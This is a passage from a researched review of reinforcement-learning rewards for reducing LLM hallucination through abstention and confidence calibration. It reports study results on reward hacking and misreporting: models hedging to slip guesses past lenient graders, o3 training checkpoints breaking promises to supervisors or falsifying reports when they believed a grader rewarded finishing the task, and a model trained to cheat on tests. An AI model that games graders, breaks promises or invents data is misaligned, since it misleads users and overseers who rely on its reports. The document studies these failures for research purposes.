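In the MATH and medical experiments, each model's prompt stated the penalty used in its training, so the prompts differed as well as the rewards. To check whether the prompt alone could explain the results, Mohamadi and colleagues took the medical model before any training with penalties and told it that the penalty for a wrong answer was either 1 point or 5. It abstained on 6.6% of the questions at the lower penalty and 5.9% at the higher one, so stating a higher penalty did not make it more cautious. The differences in the table must therefore come mainly from training.

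The results for finished models are more mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty to eleven models, and none of them ever abstained on MedQA, however large the penalty was. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. Models may react to a stated penalty mainly when the questions are obviously difficult. The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 responded more consistently, though still too weakly.

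Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by training a model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states, but two attempts largely failed. In one, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH, with each prompt stating a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, versus 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better.

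This may be because a model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as if every error lost it 3.6 points, the average penalty. It can therefore earn a good part of the available reward with one moderate level of caution, which is easier to learn than a different policy for each penalty.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 1, using the prompt wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, how often the model abstained hardly depended on the threshold. It also abstained too often at a threshold of 0, where it should always have guessed.

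These failures cast doubt on the open rubric, which relies on a single model adapting to whatever scoring rule it reads. Both teams worked with 4-billion-parameter models and one kind of problem, so larger models may well learn to adapt. But developers can't count on getting a high score on an open-rubric benchmark just by copying the rubric into the training reward.

### Models that never say "I don't know"

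A reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* when they trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model. Given the option to abstain on MATH, the model did so on only 0.03% of the problems. Training compared eight responses per problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with a ternary reward, the model still abstained on 0.0% of the test problems. Its share of wrong answers fell from 54% to 34% because it solved more problems, so a falling hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model has learned to abstain.

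Before applying the ternary reward, the team then tried fine-tuning the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". This model abstained on 39% of the problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, its error rate was 8 points lower, but its accuracy was 31 points lower. It therefore scores worse overall unless the penalty for an error is at least about four times the reward for a correct answer. Replacing answers at random may be the reason, since it trains a model to abstain regardless of whether it can solve the problem.

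Jha and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA's multiple-choice questions while keeping the reward for errors at −1. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The first row shows the untrained model with "I don't know" among its options.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
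| −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The four trained rows also differ only in their reward, and they show the expected trend. But the results are disappointing compared with the untrained model. Training with an abstention reward of 0 lowered accuracy by almost 10 points and left the error rate unchanged. Training with an abstention reward of 0.3 lowered both the error rate and accuracy by 17 points. If correct answers score 1, errors score -1 and abstentions score 0, that model does no better than the untrained one.

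Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation", which is a generous reading of this table. They tested only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by 10 points, and the experiment is weak evidence either way. Still, the results suggest that training may not improve on a model that already abstains reasonably well.

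### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A second family of rewards doesn't ask the model to abstain. The model answers every question and adds a number that states its confidence, and the reward depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, based theirs on the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced in 1950 to judge forecasts. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is

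(q − a)²

and lower is better. The reward subtracts this from the ordinary binary reward:

reward = a − (q − a)².

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a birthday. The table compares what it earns for three statements of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
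| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident statement earns almost twice as much reward as the truthful one when the answer is right, but the model is wrong 70% of the time and then loses nine times as much. The truthful statement has the highest average reward. This holds for any chance p of being right, because the average reward for stating confidence q is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. The average is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

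The binary part of the reward is necessary. If a model earned only the negative of its Brier score, it could name a date it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get the maximum score of 0. An honest guess at 30% would average −0.21. Some other measures of calibration fail even with the binary part included. With the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on the loss, the honest guess would average −0.31, so the deliberate error would still score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the binary part is combined with the Brier score.

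Qwen2.5-7B was trained twice with each reward, once on a version of HotpotQA in which some of the necessary documents were missing and once on mathematics problems. The table compares the binary reward with the calibration reward on the kind of task used in training and on five or six other benchmarks.

| Training and test | Accuracy, binary → calibration | Calibration error, binary → calibration |
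|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other benchmarks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other benchmarks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and calibration improved everywhere. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's calibration error was 0.40 to 0.45 before any training, and the binary reward raised it slightly. With the changed reward, the error was 0.21 to 0.25, which is still large.

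This comparison changes slightly more than the reward. The models trained with the calibration reward also practised writing a confidence and an analysis of their uncertainty, while the others first had to state a confidence when they were tested. Damani and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on HotpotQA. Prompting the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the model trained with the calibration reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from training rather than the prompt at test time, although practice with the format may have contributed.

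The better-calibrated model was still wrong on about 38% of the HotpotQA questions, since even a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns a positive reward on average. The new reward changes the confidence the model attaches to its errors. A wrong birthday labeled "20% sure" isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, but it becomes one if an application hides the number.

To be useful, the stated confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the number would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. On HotpotQA, given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the calibrated model assigns higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the binary model. This is an improvement, but the calibrated model still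 separates right answers from wrong ones much less well than a near-zero calibration error might suggest.

### How the two kinds of reward are related

A developer can turn stated confidence into abstentions by withholding every answer below a threshold. Wu and colleagues show that the two families of reward are closely related. They start with a ternary reward in which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, so that answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds t. They then assume that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence q is below t, and average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. With a as before, the result is

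2qa − q².

This is Damani and colleagues' reward with the brackets multiplied out. Rewarding stated confidence therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once, without stating any in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues used such rewards to train the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had failed to follow stated thresholds. They measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult math problems, the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.2 for the Qwen model and about 1.2 for GPT-5.

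The measure compares each model only with itself, so it doesn't show that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward, since the two models differ in almost every way. On SimpleQA, which differs greatly from the mathematics used in training, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that is nearly always wrong can keep its calibration error low by stating low confidence on every question, so the result is better evidence that caution transfers to other subjects than that the model can identify its few correct answers.

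The same team extended the method to the separate steps of an answer, so that an application could highlight only the doubtful steps. This would help with long answers, which a choice between answering and abstaining handles badly. The logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain was much smaller than for whole answers.

Confidence scores let one model serve every threshold, but they seem to work less well when errors are heavily penalised. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with the calibration reward and withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. With a penalty of 1, it was right on 87.3% and wrong on 7.4%, close to the results of their own model trained for that penalty (87.6% and 6.3%). With a penalty of 10, it was right on only 42.7% and wrong on 2.6%, while their own model was right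 on 62.9% and wrong on 2.8%. The threshold for a penalty of 10 is 91%, where small mistakes in the stated confidence cause the system to discard many correct answers. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, but they did give the calibration-reward model the correct threshold each time.

### Rewarding honesty more broadly

All the rewards so far apply to questions with a known answer. In a June 2026 study, OpenAI tried a more general approach, using 5% of a model's training data to reward traits such as honesty. On 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of the training, this model beat a control trained with the same amount of computing power. Two equally good models would each be expected to win about 26 or 27, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, even though scores for similar traits tend to rise and fall together.

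Matching the computing power rules out longer training as the only reason the model improved. But the 5% changed the data as well as the reward, so the study is weaker evidence about the reward itself than the TruthRL comparison is. The total also combines honesty with other traits, and honesty covers much more than fabrication. A model can become more willing to admit a mistake and still invent a birthday. The 44 wins are good evidence that rewarded traits can spread beyond the training tasks, but they don't show how much this kind of training reduces hallucination.

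## How can a changed reward go wrong?

Training with ternary rewards usually removed more wrong answers than correct ones. But it can make a model stop answering almost entirely, partly because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

### Collapse into abstention

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so when a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the difference between them doesn't affect the advantages. In a group with one abstention and three wrong birthdays, for example, the ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73. The advantage would be the same if abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0. Gao and colleagues point out that any abstention reward above the error reward gives abstention a positive advantage in such a group. Lowering the abstention reward only helps in groups that also contain a correct answer.

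Groups of errors and abstentions are common early in training, when the model still gets many questions wrong. Gao and colleagues sampled responses from Llama and Qwen and found that these groups dominated the ones that affect how often a model abstains. Each one pushes the model towards "I don't know", and because all questions share the same weights, the model also starts to abstain on questions it could have answered. Once every response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing more from that question. They call this the "abstention trap". In their runs with a ternary reward, accuracy always dropped early on. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

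Their method, KARL, uses the model's own samples to estimate which questions it can answer. If at least one response in the group is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable and gives +1 to correct answers and −1 to both errors and abstentions. If none is correct, it gives +1 to abstentions and −1 to errors. In the group of four birthdays with one right date, the abstention is back at −0.58, as under a binary reward. If the other three responses are all wrong dates, the abstention gets +1.73, as under a ternary reward.

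This reward doesn't avoid the trap by itself, because it still favours abstention in groups that contain only errors and abstentions. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, which produces no update from those groups, and the other half use the KARL reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

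The training schedule matters a lot. When Gao and colleagues used the KARL reward throughout, Llama got 36.0% of NaturalQuestions right and 14.0% wrong, close to the result with a ternary reward. When they used only the binary reward in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and did not return, because the second stage had none to reinforce.

The table compares the three rewards on NaturalQuestions, which the models were trained on, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

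| Model and test | Binary | Ternary | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 60.7 / 39.3 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 / 67.8 | 43.0 / 21.8 / 35.2 |

KARL recovers many of the correct answers that the ternary reward loses, but it always makes more errors. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the penalty. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, KARL scores higher as long as an error costs less than 1.5 points. For Qwen, the break-even is only 0.75 points. With a penalty of 1, which is what the ternary reward trains for, KARL leads in seven of the eight comparisons across four benchmarks, and Qwen on NaturalQuestions is the exception. (Gao and colleagues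 say that KARL has the highest score everywhere on a reliability measure that they use. Their own results have the ternary reward ahead for Qwen on multiple-choice science questions, by 91.1 to 89.4.)

KARL's test of what a model knows is also lenient. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 57% of the time. When this happens, KARL penalizes abstaining on that question as much as answering it wrongly, so it still encourages some of the guessing that the binary reward does.

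### Why the usual safeguard may fail

Developers normally penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point (the KL penalty). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this penalty can fail to prevent a collapse into total abstention. Suppose the model answers a question with probability g and abstains otherwise. The push from the reward and the penalty's pull back towards the original model both contain the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but about 0.001 when g is 0.001. The penalty's pull therefore fades as the model approaches total abstention, just as the reward's push does.

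The proof requires that answering every question lose points on average, and that the decision to answer depend on something the questions share, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones. Under these conditions the training curve is misleading. A model that answers everything and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 points with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. If it gradually stops answering, its average rises to 0, which looks like progress.

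Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy factual questions, which it usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 held-out easy questions. When forced to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the hard questions' contribution to the reward signal and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and didn't start again for about 6,000 steps, though that was a single run.

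Che and colleagues chose the mixture to meet the conditions of their theorem, and their models had to choose between answering and refusing with the first token. These runs therefore show that a collapse can happen, but not how often it does. Still, the theory may help explain why TruthRL avoided one. On CRAG, the untrained Llama's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by about 5 percentage points. In the KARL experiments, its wrong answers on NaturalQuestions initially outnumbered its right ones by 16.6 percentage points, so answering everything would have lost points.

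To fix this, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and is scored on both its answer and its confidence, and the application withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Their reward is similar to the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, but it gives correctness more weight than calibration. Under the Damani reward, a model that states 0% confidence gets 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so improving the answer doesn't raise its reward. The extra weight on correctness removes this problem. In Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy and calibration also improved. However, they used a trained probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that a model would state its confidence equally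 well in words.

### One penalty for every situation

Even if training is stable, a fixed penalty for wrong answers produces only one level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for help with homework, which set the confidence thresholds at 99% and 50%. A developer who wants both levels needs either two models or one that adapts its caution to a threshold in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried to train such an adaptive model and failed, as did Mohamadi and colleagues, who blamed limited model capacity.

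He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure of the Wu experiment to the same division by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, the abstentions get +1 and the errors −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect on the update. Groups that contain correct answers as well as errors and abstentions do preserve the difference, but He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

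Che and colleagues found a similar effect with a fixed penalty. Once a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right. Training then encourages answers with more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so training encourages guesses with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

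He and colleagues keep GRPO's subtraction of the group mean but drop the division. In the example above, the abstentions now get +0.5 at the lower threshold and +4.5 at the higher one. This creates a different difficulty, because the penalty, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%, and a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the update. The researchers therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by

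(1 − t)^b

where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 and an error −9 at the start, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The ratio stays the same, so the best policy doesn't change. When they fixed b at 1 from the beginning, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds, and when they left it at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

The resulting method, RLEC, worked on a 4-billion-parameter model, the same size as the one Wu and colleagues used. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with TruthRL's reward or by the method of Wu and colleagues barely responded to the threshold. Restoring the division made RLEC stop responding too. This is good evidence that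 the training algorithm was the main obstacle, and it makes the open rubric look more practical than it did after the earlier failures.

But answers that are 81% correct still fall short of a 90% threshold, and the results on obscure facts were much worse. He and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 90%, the accuracy of its answers was about 37 percentage points below the level set in the prompt, almost the same shortfall as with a binary reward. Roughly one in ten of its answers was right. Its overall score improved from −0.309 to −0.132, but a program that always abstained would have scored 0. The improvement apparently came from answering less often, and the model didn't get noticeably better at picking the questions it could answer.

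On competition mathematics, by contrast, raising the threshold, even in steps of one percentage point, removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer solvable questions to pick out. The medical results of Mohamadi and colleagues showed the same division between reasoning and facts, and the factual side matters more for hallucination.

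### Graders that make mistakes

The arithmetic of penalties assumes that the grader recognises a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts a share f of them, as language-model graders sometimes do with long but incorrect answers. An answer then earns the point if it is right, or if it is wrong and slips through. Answering pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds

(t − f)/(1 − f)

and not t. With a threshold of 50% and a grader that passes one wrong answer in five, a model does best to answer at any confidence above 37.5%. Training also gives the model a reason to find the kinds of answers that slip through most often, which would raise f over time.

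If the grader is lenient, a model can also avoid the penalty for wrong answers by hedging. Suppose it is asked for a birthday and replies, "I'm not certain, but it may have been 14 March". The grader might mark this as correct if the date is right and as an abstention if it is wrong, so the reply earns 1 or 0 and never a penalty, as in binary scoring. The model could guess every birthday this way without losing a point, and users would still get invented dates, though with a warning. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Che and colleagues note that a language-model judge that gives credit to hedged text weakens their guarantee, and they limit their claims to answers graded by a program.

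One remedy is to decide whether a response is an answer before checking whether it is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) does this when it measures abstention. A judge model labels each response as an answer, an abstention or a claim that the question is unanswerable, and is instructed to ignore correctness. Under such a rule, the hedged date should get the same label whether or not it is right. The judge must still decide where a cautious answer ends and an abstention begins.

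### Long answers

Rewarding a model based on a single verdict for a whole biography strongly encourages shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, a biography with fifty claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, compared with 82% for one with ten claims. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes work poorly for long answers.

Researchers have therefore built rewards that count claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a tool called VeriScore extracts the factual claims from a response and counts how many have support. If F of the T claims are supported, the reward is

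F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the response beats a reference response, otherwise 0).

The first term is roughly the share of supported claims. The second rewards detail, and the third depends on a language model's judgement of general quality and relevance. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The reward includes the detail term because the first term favours short, safe answers. A response with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores 0.76 on the first term, while one with five claims, all supported, scores 0.83. If λ is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural, the longer response scores higher on the two terms combined, 1.05 to 1.01, despite its four unsupported claims.

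This weight is an error penalty in another form. Suppose the model that wrote the longer response could add a 21st claim. On the first term alone, adding it raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported exceeds 76%, the response's current score. With λ at 0.1, the threshold drops to about 68%. A developer who raises λ to get fuller answers therefore also trains the model to include more doubtful claims. The formula doesn't show what the right balance is.

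Other projects use similar corrections. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes adding detail and relevance terms to a VeriScore reward to prevent overly short responses. It compares this with a binary reward that checks a response against retrieved documents. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores responses against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, then adds a penalty for excessive length and a general quality score from a preference reward model. If that model has the preference for confident text that other researchers have found in reward models, the quality score could bring back some of the overconfidence that the factual score removes.

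Counting claims also rewards true statements that don't help the user. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-examined a claim-based reward called FactGRPO and found that its relevance term contributes little, so an irrelevant true claim is rewarded as much as a relevant one. In biographies, the reward rose with the number of these filler claims. A model asked for a birthday could in principle increase its reward by adding facts about March. However, filler appeared in about two-fifths of the long responses from every method that produced them, so the finding shows that the reward favors filler but doesn't establish that it caused all of it.

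KnowRL, another reward in the same comparison, lost most of its connection to factual accuracy when the prompts changed. Its factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and ordinary questions don't have one. A developer could see this reward rise during training without the model becoming more factual.

### Honesty or pleasing the grader

Even a reward with none of these faults doesn't determine what the model learns. A model that says "I don't know" may have learned to report its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that graders reward this answer. Both models behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty.

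*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, introduces a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it does what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what an automated grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They then fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite versions of these documents. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The model is reward-seeking if the copies behave differently and each does what its grader rewards. The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise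 a test.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs for a coding task, so it must either break the promise or fail the task. The researchers used checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

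Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promises about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. So it was honest mainly when it believed honesty earned a reward, even though the leadership in that version wanted the opposite. The training run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so the result doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

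Faulty graders might strengthen a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. When the models chose between two styles of code, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. If training on answers that fool a grader has a similar effect, a grader that passes confident falsehoods could make a model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, as well as teaching it false facts. The study did not test this.

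The study is only indirect evidence about hallucination. Its tests involve code, promises and reports, and a model that breaks a promise can detect that it is doing so. The results therefore apply most closely to the agents that failed to find data and invented it, and less to a model that guesses a birthday. None of the checkpoints was trained on a reward for admitting uncertainty, so the results can't show that TruthRL or KARL produces models that abstain only to please a grader.

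The possibility of reward-seeking makes a good test result harder to interpret. The model trained with TruthRL stayed cautious on unfamiliar benchmarks, but those were also short factual questions that look like a test. A model that had learned to avoid wrong answers only when it seemed to be graded would do as well on them as one that had learned to be honest, and could go back to guessing when a conversation looked different. Reward-seeking is worrying when a model does what it predicts a grader would reward even though the user wants something else. A model that adjusts to a threshold in the prompt, as RLEC's does, doesn't raise this worry, because the user has asked for that level of risk.

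Researchers could use the same method to test this directly. They could take a model trained to abstain and teach one copy that graders penalise wrong answers but users want guesses, and another that graders reward guessing but users don't want it. If the second copy invented many more birthdays than the first, the model's earlier caution would have depended on its beliefs about the grader. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the study, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said the technique could probably measure other dispositions, such as sycophancy, but that they hadn't explored this much.

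Another approach is to ask the model for a separate account of its behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. An agent that made up earnings figures could then admit this in the report, even if its main answer hid it. But the report is also a trained response, so its honesty could depend on what the model believes about the grader.

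## Have evaluations that penalise errors changed the models?

Kalai and colleagues argued for rescoring evaluations in September 2025, and two months later a public benchmark appeared that subtracts points for wrong answers. Comparing models released before and after the benchmark gives a rough natural experiment on whether developers respond to such scoring. There is no control group, because the benchmark became available to every developer at the same time. Each new model also differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

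### A benchmark that subtracts errors

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. At launch, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested models must answer from memory, without a search tool.

Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), makes almost the same argument as Kalai and colleagues, but mainly for factual knowledge, because an attempt that may fail can still be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature.

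The main result is a net score from −100 to 100. A correct answer counts as +1, an error as −1 and an abstention as 0, so the confidence threshold is 50%. The firm also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate. Here and below, the denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions not answered correctly, including partial answers and abstentions.

The penalty gave different scores to models with the same accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes the benchmark, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, the highest share when the benchmark launched. But their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which puts their net scores at about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and only two other models scored above 0.

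The hallucination rate is much less useful on its own, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard (1%), presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question.

A few other evaluations now distinguish errors from abstentions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score using the same values of +1, 0 and −1. Google's factuality benchmark has a separate "hedging rate". Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends this measure to journalists because a model that hedges more may be more useful to them than one that always answers.

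Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding false details to good work. But a document that honestly leaves out a required part also fails, so a model that can't supply that part loses nothing by inventing it.

### How much the headline index rewards abstaining

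AA-Omniscience partly meets Kalai and colleagues' demand for a change in the most influential scores. Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, in January 2026, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Its weight is small, though. The November 2026 version of the index combines nine evaluations. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and only 5 for avoiding hallucinations. The other eight mostly record whether a model completes a task or gets the right answer, and none lists any credit for declining to answer. In HLE-Diamond, which replaced Humanity's Last Exam in the index, models are asked to state their confidence in each answer, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. The index has dropped MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two of the accuracy benchmarks that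 Kalai and colleagues reviewed, but has replaced them mainly with pass-or-fail tests.

Within the 15%, however, the incentive to abstain is surprisingly strong. Suppose a model gets 570 of 1,000 questions right and 370 wrong and leaves 60 unanswered, which is roughly what GPT-5.5 did. Its hallucination rate is 370/430, or 86%, and the two parts earn it

10 × 0.57 + 5 × (1 − 0.86) = 6.4 points out of 15.

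If this model attempts one more question and gets it wrong, it loses about 0.012 points. If it gets the question right, it gains 0.01 points for accuracy but loses just as much on the other part, because its 370 errors are now a larger share of the remaining 429 questions. So the model gains nothing from answering, even when its answer is sure to be right.

More generally, let A be the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions. In units where accuracy counts 2 and avoiding hallucination counts 1, an extra right answer adds 2 − H/(1 − A) and an extra error subtracts 1/(1 − A). Answering therefore raises the score only if the chance of being right exceeds

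1/(2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

For Claude Opus 4.7, which abstained far more often than GPT-5.5, the threshold is about 58%. For some very accurate models that rarely abstain, it is slightly above 100%, so an extra correct answer would lower their score. This is a flaw in the formula, but it means the AA-Omniscience part of the index discourages guessing more than the net score does.

Reducing hallucinations can also earn enough points to change rankings. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, avoiding hallucinations counted for 4% of the score. Claude Opus 4.8 had 56 points and GPT-5.5 had 55. If GPT-5.5 had lowered its hallucination rate from 86% to 36%, the rate of Claude Opus 4.7, it would have gained two points and probably overtaken Opus 4.8, provided it kept most of its correct answers. A developer that wanted to lead this index therefore had a reason to reduce hallucinations,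 although it could have gained the same two points from better coding or reasoning.

### Results since November 2025

The table shows results for models from the three developers. Where the firm gives a net score and a hallucination rate but no accuracy, accuracy follows from the definitions. The share of wrong answers is H(1 − A), so the net score is A − H(1 − A), and therefore

A = (net score + H)/(1 + H).

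Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy works out to (0.26 + 0.36)/1.36, or about 46%. The formula can be checked against GPT-5.5, since all three of its figures are public. Its 57% accuracy and 86% hallucination rate give a net score of 20, which matches the reported score.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
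| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | – | – | – | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | about 62% | about 19% | about 19% | 51% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | – | – | – | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
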